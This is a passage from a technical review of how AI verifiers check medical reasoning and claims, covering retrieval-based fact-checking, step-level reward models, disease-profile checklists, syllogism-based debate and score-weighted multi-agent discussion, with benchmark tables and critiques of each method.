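| Population or condition too broad or too narrow | 57.5% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 56.0% |
| Weak source, such as a small study or opinion piece | 62.0% | 56.5% | 28.0% | 46.5% |
| On topic but neither for nor against the claim | 46.5% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 41.0% |
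| Cut off from necessary context | 3.5% | 0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Good in every respect | 2.0% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| Recall of the whole system with GPT-5.4 | 19.8% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 25.6% |

Qwen3 found good passages seven times as often as MedCPT, but the system caught only 22 of the 86 errors with Qwen3, compared with 17 with MedCPT, a difference that could easily be chance. The better passages mostly led GPT-5.4 to accept more claims. When Qwen3 replaced MedCPT, the share of claims with no evidence fell from 26.0% to 8.0%, while the share marked supported rose from 65.0% to 78.3% and the share marked refuted rose only from 5.0% to 7.1%. Many of the newly supported claims are no doubt true. But when a claim about a real condition is false, the retriever still finds passages about that condition, and these can look like support.

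### Faults in the reasoning, and an old model with the highest recall

Claude also labelled 281 written justifications from each verifier. The columns run from the verifier with the most fault-free justifications to the one with the fewest. A justification can have several faults.

| | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6 | Mistral Small 4 | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored relevant passages | 3.2% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 16.4% | 20.6% |
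| Relied on off-topic or weak passages | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Misread a passage | 1.4% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| Concluded more than the passages allow | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| Left a conflict between passages unresolved | 2.5% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Lacked basic clinical reasoning | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
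| Too confident | 2.8% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 11.7% |
| Too hesitant | 2.5% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Gave a verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Used information from outside the passages | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| No fault at any step | 89% | 79% | 75% | 71% | 67% | 64% |
| Recall, double-checked subset | 25.6% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 34.9% |
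| Precision, double-checked subset | 56.4% | 63.3% | 58.6% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

GPT-5.4 reasoned without a fault 89% of the time but still missed about three quarters of the errors. The labels measure whether a justification follows from the passages, and the prompt restricted the verifier to those passages. If they don't expose an error, a verifier that reads them correctly will answer "supported" or "no evidence". A clinician marking the same sentence can also use her own medical knowledge.

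The labels are less reliable here than for the passages. Claude and the human annotators agreed on 80% of individual judgements about 60 justifications. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.26 on whether a verifier had picked the right passages. The large gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 is probably real, but differences of a few points mean little.

The first five verifiers in the table rank in the same order on recall as on quality of reasoning. But Mistral Small 3, released in January 2025, has the worst reasoning and the highest recall. It caught 30 of the 86 errors, while GPT-5.4 caught 22. Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to lucky guesses. Mistral Small 3 certainly rejects more readily, since it also rejected 25 of the cleared sentences, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4. In total, it made a net 16 more rejections than GPT-5.4, and half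 of them were right. Random rejections would have been right 38% of the time on this subset, so the extra catches may be luck, but 16 sentences are too few to tell. The difference in recall between the two models isn't statistically significant either.

A direct test would count the errors a verifier caught for the same reason as the clinician. The researchers ran this test once, counting any verdict other than "supported" as a rejection. The system caught 48 of the 86 errors, 38 for the clinician's reason and 10 for another reason. For the remaining 38 errors, it marked every claim as supported.

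GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its recall was 25.6% at both. Medical training may have helped a little, since MedGemma caught 14 errors while Gemma 3, which has the same architecture and initial training, caught 7. Six models and one dataset are not enough to establish the researchers' conclusion that the failures are fundamental to retrieve-then-verify in open-ended medicine. The results do show that models ranked higher in general did not always catch more errors.

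### What 86 confirmed errors can show

Of the 139 sentences that the five clinicians cleared in the second review, 63 simply had no factual error. For the rest, the original complaint concerned an omission, was only a general comment, or was replaced by a new complaint about an omission. The recall of 17.0% on the full set therefore counts many harmless sentences as missed errors. GPT-5.4 refuted something in 25.6% of the confirmed errors but in only 12% of the cleared sentences, so its verdicts are somewhat informative.

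However, the clinicians saw the votes and reasoning of all six verifiers. If some clinicians cleared a sentence because every verifier had accepted it, the review excluded errors that the verifiers had missed, and the 25.6% figure overstates the verifiers' reliability.

Precision on the subset is weak evidence of how a verifier would perform in practice, because clinicians had already objected to every sentence in it. F1 is no better, since a program that rejected all 225 sentences would score 55.3%, higher than any verifier in the study.

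The subset also leaves out any errors that the first clinicians missed, and there may be many. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had GPT-5 look for errors in MedExpert and gave medical experts 124 sections where it disagreed with the original labels. When GPT-5 had found an error and the clinicians had not, the experts agreed with GPT-5 78% of the time, though they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert does. Some of the errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but an error about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure could matter a great deal.

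Some of the 640 apparent false alarms in the Johns Hopkins study may be real errors. In Cecil and Freedman's own collection of chatbot answers, GPT-5's precision was 2% when measured against the first annotators' unanimous verdict, and 90% after experts settled the disputed sections. A single annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors in that final reference. But the experts read GPT-5's comments before deciding, and they often disagreed with one another.

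The recall estimates are fairly rough because they are based on 86 errors. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 17.5% to 35.7%. Even the upper end is far below the 81.4% on SciFact, so a good score on ready-made claims is a poor predictor of performance on long medical answers. The subset is too small to rank the better verifiers.

### Searching again

A verifier can start another search if the first one doesn't find the needed evidence. In *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is a small medical model that reads the retrieved passages, keeps the relevant ones and writes a new query if something is missing, for up to three rounds. A second model drafts an answer from the remaining passages. The verifier then labels each claim in the draft, and the second model can revise it once to remove unsupported claims.

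Phasook and colleagues tested their system on 500 expert-written medical questions. On questions that ask why a given answer is wrong, they scored how much of the reference answer each response covered. The writer alone scored 0.358 and the full system scored 0.559, slightly above the 0.539 of a medical model more than four times the writer's size. On short-answer questions, the score rose from 0.168 to 0.269, while the larger model reached 0.338. The contest allowed only three submissions, so they could not test the search without the verifier, and the gain may come entirely from giving the writer the search results.

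Their final check also uses only passages that the verifier selected, so if the verifier discards a passage that contradicts the answer, the check will miss the contradiction. The researchers argue that another round can't make an answer less factual, but they assume that the verifier's corrections do no harm on balance, which is in doubt.

### Giving the checkers different sources

Agents that check one another against the same documents, like the judges in Ji's panel, share those documents' gaps and mistakes. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses separate sources to try to avoid this when looking for errors in clinical notes. One expert agent searches only material from the Mayo Clinic, and the other searches only WebMD, a health website for consumers. Each decides whether the note contains an error and, if so, names the wrong term and the right one. If they disagree, each writes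 a reply to the other.

A judge then reads the debate along with new passages from both sources, and checks each expert's claims against the source the other expert used. The judge is not given the clinical note, and You et al. hope this makes it weigh the evidence instead of forming its own opinion of the case. But without the note, the judge can't tell if an expert has misquoted it or invented a finding, and invented findings can spread through a discussion.

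The test used 597 notes from *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024). Annotators made each note by inserting a right or wrong answer to a medical exam question into the question's case description. With GPT-4o in every role and a few worked examples in the prompt, BLUEmed classified 69.1% of the notes correctly. It accepted 36% of the notes that contained an error and rejected about 25% of the correct ones. A single agent classified 57.3% correctly with Mayo Clinic as its only source and 59.0% with WebMD. Debate without documents reached 55.9%, because the agents flagged errors in nearly every note.

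These baselines look weak. Ben Abacha and colleagues gave GPT-4o one plain prompt, without search or debate, and it was right on 65.8% of a larger set of 925 notes that includes these 597. BLUEmed's advantage over simply asking the model may therefore be only a few points, though the comparison is rough because the sets differ. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 lowered BLUEmed's accuracy to 61.5%. Two doctors who judged 569 notes from the larger set scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

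The other 328 of the 925 test notes in *MEDEC* come from real hospital records, and each error planted in them had to contradict at least two other parts of the same note. You and colleagues didn't use these notes, which would be a better test of checking against a patient's record. They also didn't run BLUEmed with both experts using the same source, so their results can't show whether giving the experts different sources mattered.

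*Tool-MAD* does include that comparison. One of its agents searches a stored copy of Wikipedia and the other searches the live web. After each round, both agents rewrite their queries in response to each other's arguments and search again. The system scores each answer for faithfulness (the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support) and relevance (how closely it fits the question). A debate can end early only if the agents agree and both answers pass 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance.

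With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on four sets of general factual claims averaged 63.3% when both agents used Wikipedia, 62.9% when both used the web and 71.0% when each had its own source. Each set had only 200 claims, but the mixed pair was the most accurate on all four, so different sources seem to help. Rewriting the queries added less, between 0 and 2.5 points.

The gain in this comparison could come from the extra documents rather than from dividing them between debaters, since a pair with two sources has more material than a pair with one. Nobody tested a single agent with access to both sources.

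The medical results are less encouraging. On 200 exam questions from MedQA, *Tool-MAD* scored 77.0% and a debate whose documents stay fixed scored 74.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions with the answer yes, no or maybe, *Tool-MAD* scored 29.0%, below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing, and the other debate systems did worse.

Separate sources can fill a gap when one of them has the missing document, but they help less with the other failures in the Johns Hopkins study. The Google results on orthostatic hypotension came from several unrelated institutions, and GPT-5.4 misread the carefully worded pages as well as the loosely worded one. An answer that repeated the UCLA Health wording would receive a full score for faithfulness. In BLUEmed, both experts are the same model, so they may misread two different websites in the same way.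 If both report an error and each names a wrong term and a replacement, their agreement overrides the judge.

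## Judging plausibility and logical consistency step by step

A document search can confirm every fact in an argument and still miss a fault in how the facts fit together. To find such faults, a verifier has to go through the argument step by step. Designers often ask it for a single verdict on whether a step is "correct", which merges three separate tests:

- Plausibility: is the step believable in the light of general medical knowledge?
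- Inference: does it follow from the earlier steps?
- Consistency: does it contradict an earlier step or the patient's record?

### A convincing argument for the wrong drug

Take an invented patient, a woman of 72 with burning and frequent urination. Her record shows a temperature of 38.6 °C last night and an eGFR, a measure of kidney function, of 24. Anything below 30 means severely reduced function. The laboratory hasn't returned her urine culture yet. An agent argues as follows:

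1. Burning and frequent urination suggest a urinary tract infection.
2. The culture grew *E. coli*, which the antibiotic nitrofurantoin usually kills.
3. She has no fever, so the infection has probably not spread beyond the bladder.
4. Nitrofurantoin is a standard treatment for bladder infections, so she should take it.

This would be good advice for many patients, but not for her. Her fever suggests that the infection may have reached the kidneys, and nitrofurantoin works only in the urine. The drug also gets into the urine through the kidneys, and hers are too weak for it to be effective or safe. The table shows the results of each test on the three flaws.

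| Flaw | Plausibility | Inference | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 invents a culture result | Passes, since *E. coli* is the usual cause | Passes, since it reports a finding and infers nothing | Passes, since the record has no result to contradict |
| Step 3 denies the fever | Passes, since bladder infections often cause none | Passes, since the conclusion is reasonable without a fever | Fails, if the verifier reads the record |
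| Step 4 ignores her kidneys | Passes, since the drug is a standard treatment | Passes, unless the verifier asks what else must be true | Passes, unless the verifier knows the kidney limit and looks up her eGFR |

A plausibility rating catches none of these flaws. The invented culture result passes all three tests, and a verifier can catch it only by checking whether the record contains it (groundedness).

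The verifier therefore needs the record as well as the argument. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into the work of AI agents that use patient records and had six open-weight models judge the resulting 416 faulty runs. Judges that saw only the final answer wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Access to the clinical evidence made them much more reliable. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values, like the temperature in step 3, by 0.18. This may be because a fluent explanation makes a wrong value look right. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

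### Labels, scores and a rule for combining them

A step-level verifier, or process reward model, is trained to score each step of an argument. Training one requires many arguments with a label for every step. Doctors can write these labels, but their time is expensive, so researchers often generate them automatically.

One method labels a step by having a model finish the argument from that step many times. The label is the share of completions that reach the known answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. If six of eight completions from step 2 end correctly, the step gets 0.75. This measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. If the question were only what is wrong with the woman, the invented culture result would probably get a high label, because it points towards an infection. The method can also undervalue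 sound early steps when the completions go wrong later. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note this weakness in their review of earlier work.

In another method, researchers take an argument they believe to be correct and have a model alter some of its steps. They label the altered steps "wrong" and the others "right".

During training, the verifier takes the question and the argument so far as input and outputs a probability p that the current step is right. The penalty is −log p if the step is labeled "right" and −log(1 − p) if it is labeled "wrong". For a wrong step, the penalty is about 2.3 if p is 0.9 and about 0.1 if p is 0.1. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) applies this method to radiology reports, with one label per sentence. Its verifier also takes its own labels for earlier sentences as input, so one mistake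 can affect later labels.

A rule then turns the step scores into a score for the whole argument. Suppose the four steps above score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.80. Their average is 0.74, which hides the bad step. The minimum is 0.30 and the product is 0.21, so both reveal it. But every added step that scores below 1 lowers the product, so ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, although none of them looks doubtful. It is therefore fairer to use the product only to compare arguments of similar length.

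Zheng and colleagues used the minimum to weight votes on two sets of medical exam questions. Three models each wrote 64 arguments per question, and each argument's vote counted in proportion to its score. Accuracy was 0.24 to 1.10 points higher than with an ordinary majority vote, but only one of the six gains was statistically significant. Choosing the highest-scoring argument's answer was less accurate than voting in five of the six cases. *MAPLE* (2026) also combines step scores with voting, but it trains the answering model on the winning answers, so a false acceptance could affect later answers too.

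### A verifier that searches before it rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used no step labels. Their verifier, Med-TIV, gives one verdict on a whole argument. Before giving the verdict, it can search PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks, read the results and search again.

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write. The verifier made eight attempts at each example. An attempt earned a reward if its verdict matched the label and its output had the required format, and training made the better attempts more likely. Since the method compares attempts with one another, the verifier learns nothing from an example if all eight earn the same reward. The researchers dropped those examples and drew new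 ones until they had 20,000 on which the verifier was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They ran up to two rounds of this training, using Llama 3.1 8B as the main starting model.

In a test of the verifier Med-TIV, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote up to 32 arguments per question. Med-TIV removed those it judged wrong, and a majority vote among the rest decided the answer.

| Test | One answer | With Med-TIV |
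|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.96% | 75.26% |
| MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions | 56.56% | 64.70% |
| MMLU-Med, general medical knowledge | 76.96% | 85.58% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 12.15% | 16.04% |

The paper reports relative gains of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA, which amount to 14.3 and 3.9 percentage points. A plain majority vote reached 66.38% on MedQA, so the verifier accounts for about nine of the 14 points. When the larger Qwen2.5-32B wrote the arguments, voting alone reached 75.26%, and Med-TIV raised this only to 75.96%.

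Part of the gain may come from the verifier's own medical knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B answers 70.93% of MedQA correctly by itself, ten points more than the model it was checking. But a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that wrote the arguments, brought accuracy to 72.35%, six points above voting, so the training seems to help. Search contributed little. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 69.60% with a verifier trained without search and 70.54% with one that could search.

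Med-TIV also writes a critique, but its reward depends only on the verdict and the format. A verifier that rejects a wrong argument for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that finds the actual mistake. The gains in accuracy therefore don't show whether Med-TIV can locate a faulty step.

### Which faulty steps verifiers find

*MedPRMBench* tests how well models judge individual reasoning steps. It contains 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct argument and a copy in which models inserted errors of one to three types, drawn from a list of 14. One altered copy includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis, so checking only the final answer would miss the error. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. When physicians independently labelled the same steps, they agreed on 84.7% of them, so some of the verifiers' apparent mistakes may be debatable.

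The table shows results on the altered arguments. The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones.

| Verifier | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0% | 72.3% | 67.8 |
| Med-PRM, an earlier medical step-level verifier | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
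| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Zheng and colleagues | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the 20 models that worked from a prompt alone, though current models may do better. A typical altered argument has nine or ten steps, about three of them wrong. At GPT-5.4's rates, it would miss fewer than one of the wrong steps on average, but would also reject one or two correct ones. QwQ-32B caught more errors than any other verifier in the table only because it rejected nearly everything.

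The small model that Zheng and colleagues trained rejected far fewer correct steps. In 89.0% of the altered arguments, the first step it flagged was the first one with an error, and it flagged a step in only 2.0% of the correct arguments. However, they had trained it on 6,870 other questions with errors inserted in the same way.

Even so, it was much weaker on some types of error. It caught 97.5% of steps with altered numbers and 96.8% of those that wrongly dismissed alternatives, but only 68.8% of those that skipped a safety check, like step 4 above, and 53.4% of those that lacked a prerequisite. Adding examples of skipped safety checks to the training raised the catch rate for that type by about 20 points, but also raised the rate of false alarms on correct arguments by 1.6 points. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the same weakness outside medicine. When checking reasoning about images,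 both human readers and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more trouble spotting a missing premise than an inconsistency or a fabrication.

Other medical tests require models to identify the faulty sentence in a clinical note. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that models often identified the right type of error but placed it in the neighbouring sentence, a mistake that physicians rarely made. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compared each faulty note with its correct version and found that models could locate the evidence related to an error but could not judge it. Some models had high F1 scores mainly because they tended to answer "error" for both versions.

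Step-level verifiers began in mathematics, where their scores have dropped steeply on harder material. On ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 for finding the first error. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses frontier models' answers to recent competition-level problems, the same verifier scores 37.3. Models wrote the solutions in both collections, so the drop probably comes from harder problems and more sophisticated mistakes.

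Most of these tests also give a verifier credit for locating an error, even if it explains the error incorrectly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is stricter because it compares the verifier's reason with the reports of expert referees. However, its collection of research-level proofs has only 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

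Researchers insert errors so that they know where the errors are. Zheng and colleagues list the use of inserted errors as a limitation of *MedPRMBench*, because the mistakes models make on their own may be different.

In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) report even better figures on inserted errors, and they also tested their verifier on natural ones. Their system predicts a patient's risk of an outcome, such as death within a year, and writes a rationale that quotes the patient's record for each risk factor. To train the verifier, they had GPT-4o-mini make 30 altered copies of each rationale, with three to seven altered steps per copy. It invented findings, changed numbers or dates, made specific claims vague, misstated how much a finding contributed to the prediction, or moved a citation to another document.

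The verifier reached an AUROC of 0.978 on patients outside the training data, meaning a randomly chosen unaltered step scored higher than a randomly chosen altered one 97.8% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.947. When Li and colleagues multiplied the step scores within each rationale, the original ranked above its altered copy in 98.8% of pairs.

Such results may not carry over to natural errors, partly because an inserted error often clashes with the text around it. If someone deletes the fever from step 3 but a later step still mentions it, the verifier can notice the mismatch. When a model itself overlooks the fever, the rest of its argument usually fits the mistake. Li and colleagues paraphrased some of the unaltered steps so that the verifier could not learn to recognise rewritten text, but paraphrasing doesn't make an altered fact fit its surroundings.

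The training labels can also be wrong. The unaltered rationales came from a language model too, and every step in them was labeled correct. If any contained a natural mistake, the verifier was trained to accept it.

Natural errors also differ in kind. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were ending the search for evidence too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and sticking to a first impression. EviGen's training data contains five types of error. One is invented information, which was rare in the 2026 study, and none is settling on a diagnosis too soon. A model may also be prone to the same errors as the model it checks, and so may fail to notice them.

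To test the verifier on natural errors, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write ten rationales for each of 300 patients. The verifier ranked each patient's ten rationales, and GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in each rationale followed from its quotations.

| Verifier's ranking | Share that passed GPT-4o's check |
|---|---|
| Top three | 57.9% |
| Fourth to sixth | 52.4% |
| Seventh to ninth | 52.1% |
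| Last | 42.3% |

The lowest-ranked rationales had a pass rate about 12 points below the average of the others. But those ranked fourth to sixth did barely better than those ranked seventh to ninth, and picking the verifier's favourite instead of a random rationale would have raised the pass rate only from 53.0% to 56.7%. This is far below the 98.8% on altered copies.

The two figures are not directly comparable because GPT-4o makes mistakes and checked only the reasoning, while the verifier also checks for wrong citations and distorted contributions. No clinician labelled the individual steps, so the verifier's false acceptance rate for natural errors is unknown. Li and colleagues call the verifier a preliminary screening tool, which seems right. It can pick out some of the worst rationales, but a high score is weak evidence that a rationale is sound.

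Training on inserted errors has shown similar limits outside medicine. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on inserted errors in simple puzzles did worse than models that learned from their own attempts. The models trained on inserted errors also recognised errors much more often than they could correct them.

### Listing what a diagnosis requires

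A diagnosis made too soon is hard to catch step by step, because every step on the page may be true. The fault is in what the argument leaves out. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, approach this by writing down in advance what each diagnosis requires. They had a language model draw up disease profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists:

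- the typical picture of the disease and the findings that support it;
- findings that count against it;
- similar diseases that a doctor must rule out;
- information and tests that the diagnosis needs;
- conditions for treating the diagnosis as settled.

When a model proposes a disease, VeriDx looks up the disease's profile, compares each requirement with the patient's record and the model's plan, and labels it satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has looked for a finding, the requirement is unresolved, not violated. The verifier can then add a missing test or an overlooked disease, or postpone the final diagnosis. It may remove a diagnosis only when the record contains explicit evidence against it.

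MedCollab's formula could accept a diagnosis of a blood clot in the lung without a scan because the diagnosis was plausible and nothing contradicted it. A VeriDx profile for this disease would require imaging. Without a scan, that requirement would be unresolved, so the clot would stay on the list of possibilities and the verifier could order the scan. A general plausibility rating can't show that the scan is missing, since a diagnosis is equally plausible whether or not anyone has done the test that would confirm it or rule it out.

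Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult respiratory cases from real patients. Models received the evidence in three stages and had to update their diagnoses and order tests along the way. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1 against experts' answers. The table shows the scores for GPT-5.5.

| Task | GPT-5.5 alone | With VeriDx | With VeriDx but no disease profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
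| Revising the diagnosis after new evidence | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Choosing tests | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The profiles account for most of the gain. Profiles written by specialists raised the final diagnosis score only from 0.71 to 0.72. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly. The gain in the final diagnosis is smaller than the other two gains, partly because the verifier can improve a list of tests just by adding items from the profile.

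These scores rate the revised diagnoses and plans, so they don't measure how often the labels are right. A language model extracts the evidence and decides whether it meets each requirement, and Cao and Chen acknowledge that an early misreading can affect everything after it. If the model overlooked the fever in a record, a perfect profile would not help. VeriDx also needs a suitable profile for each disease, and Cao and Chen have tested it only in respiratory medicine.

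### Putting the premises into logical form

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedLA*, make hidden premises visible without a separate profile for each disease. Their agents write every step as a syllogism, which consists of a general medical rule, a fact about the patient and a conclusion. Step 4 of the argument about nitrofurantoin would become:

- Rule: nitrofurantoin is a suitable treatment for bladder infections.
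- Patient fact: this woman has a bladder infection.
- Conclusion: nitrofurantoin is suitable for her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must be in them. The rule is false as written, because the drug is unsuitable for people whose kidneys work poorly. Another agent may have written a syllogism with that restriction as its rule and the patient's eGFR of 24 as its fact. Comparing the two syllogisms shows exactly where the agents disagree, whereas two plausibility ratings would show only that one agent rated the drug higher.

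In MedLA, one agent first extracts rules and patient facts from the question, and another splits the question into smaller ones. Several medical agents then link syllogisms into trees that lead to an answer. A credibility agent rates each syllogism high, medium or low. The medical agents discuss the low-rated ones, reading one another's trees and revising their own. The system then merges the trees and produces a final answer.

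With Llama 3.1 8B, MedLA raised average accuracy on MedDDx, a set of questions about telling similar diseases apart, from 36.9% to 44.3%. The gain was largest on the hardest questions. Ma and colleagues also used those questions to test MedLA as they removed its components one after another.

| Version, hardest MedDDx questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MedLA | 41.7% |
| Without revision | 38.6% |
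| Also without credibility labels | 37.2% |
| Also without syllogism trees | 34.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.2% |

The credibility labels added only 1.4 points, less than revision or the trees, and the experiment doesn't show how often they were correct. The labels are also a language model's judgments, because MedLA writes its syllogisms as ordinary text and has no program to prove whether a conclusion follows. The model also supplies the medical rules, without searching outside sources. If no agent mentions kidney function, the trees will contain no conflict involving it, though a checklist like VeriDx's could still prompt a model to consider it.

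Logical form can even make a false premise more convincing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a verifier that had to justify every deduction in a proof. It failed to verify only three of the valid proofs, but it could accept false ones that presented unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics in a rigorous format. MedLA's credibility agent could accept a false medical rule in the same way, particularly one about a rare disease or a new drug.

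## How scores filter and reweight arguments across rounds

Once a verifier has scored an argument, the system can delete the argument before the next round, lower the weight of the agent that made it, or stop the discussion. These actions differ in how easily a later round can undo a mistake. An agent whose weight was lowered can regain it by scoring better later. A deleted argument returns only if an agent generates it again and the system accepts it. If the system stops the discussion, there is no later round in which to correct the mistake.

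### Deleting arguments between rounds

In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested deleting answers from a debate with three agents and two rounds. After the first round, the model marks each answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the system removes the "no" answers. A stricter setting also removes the "not sure" answers. A second version instead keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording is most predictable to the model.

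All three agents run on the same model, so the system filters the answers once for all of them. If the filter deletes a right answer, even the agent that wrote it no longer sees it. That agent can still solve the problem again, but it now does so while seeing the wrong answers that remain.

Tian and colleagues justify deletion with a formula in which an agent that reads N wrong answers is right with probability exp(−αN), where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. Deleting wrong answers always helps under this formula, but it has no term for right answers, so deleting them does no harm. If the filter deleted everything, N would be zero and the agent would be certain to answer correctly, even though it also had nothing to read in the first round and could still answer wrongly. The formula therefore can't be used to work out how many right answers a filter can delete before it does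 more harm than good.

Filtering by the model's own marks raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.2 points on competition mathematics, but lowered it from 91.8% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics. For a version of the model trained for mathematics, the perplexity filter raised accuracy on the competition problems by 9.0 points to 80.2%, but a vote over six samples from the same model, without debate, reached 82.0%. Filtering also worked worst where there were the most wrong answers to remove. Qwen2.5-7B identified every wrong answer on about 71% of the grade-school problems but only 7% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

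A filter can also select for variety instead of correctness. The one in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) drops answers that repeat the majority view, so that agents read real disagreement in the next round. If the filter would drop every answer, the system goes back to an unfiltered debate, which is a simple safeguard against the worst kind of false rejection.

### Four rounds of MedCollab's weights

Besides accepting or rejecting each diagnosis by its score, MedCollab calculates an "inconsistency" σ for each specialist in each round and updates the specialist's weight:

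σ = 1 − average score of the specialist's diagnoses

new weight = old weight × exp(−0.8σ)

It then divides every weight by the total, so the weights add up to one. All specialists start with equal weights, and the discussion lasts at most four rounds.

Suppose specialist A has a σ of 0.2 in every round and specialist B has 0.5. Each update multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by exp(0.8 × 0.3), or about 1.27. Over four updates, A's share rises from 50% to 56%, 62%, 67% and then 72%.

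The weights help choose the chain of related diagnoses that goes into the report. Suppose A supports a chain with one relation rated 0.7, and B supports a rival chain with one relation rated 0.9. At equal weights, B's chain scores higher, at 0.45 to 0.35. After two updates to the weights, A's chain scores higher, at 0.43 to 0.34, even though its relation still has the lower rating.

"Inconsistency" is a misleading name, since a specialist that never contradicts itself still gets a high σ if its diagnoses score badly. Averaging the scores also penalizes a specialist for raising alternatives. In the earlier example of the man who fell from a ladder, a specialist that proposed only the rib fracture would have a σ of 0.05. If it also mentioned the possible blood clot, as a careful doctor would, its σ would rise to about 0.16 and its weight would fall.

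Suppose instead that B's diagnoses are better supported, but the verifier scores them lower because B's disease is rare and seems implausible. The arithmetic is the same, so B ends up with 28% of the weight despite being the better specialist. The update can't reveal the mistake because its only input is the verifier's scores.

Repetition makes this worse. If both specialists repeat their arguments and the verifier repeats its scores, later rounds add no new information. A's share still climbs from 56% to 72%, because the formula counts each repeated score as new evidence.

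A verifier that misjudges the specialists in early rounds can offset the error by scoring them correctly later, because a specialist's final weight before normalization depends only on the sum of its σ values. This takes as many correct rounds as there were wrong ones, and MedCollab has only four rounds in total. If the verifier swaps the two specialists' scores in the first two rounds and gets them right in the last two, the weights return to 50% each. If it swaps them in three of the four rounds, the better specialist finishes with a weight of 38%.

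### What the multiplicative-weights guarantee covers

MedCollab updates its weights with Hedge, an algorithm in the multiplicative-weights family that *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys. In the survey's introductory example, a person consults n experts each morning to predict whether a stock will rise, and learns from the market each evening which experts were wrong. Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate. MedCollab uses η = 0.8 and takes σ as the loss.

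If all losses lie between −1 and 1 and η is at most 1, then for every expert:

Hedge's total loss ≤ that expert's total loss + η × S + ln(n)/η

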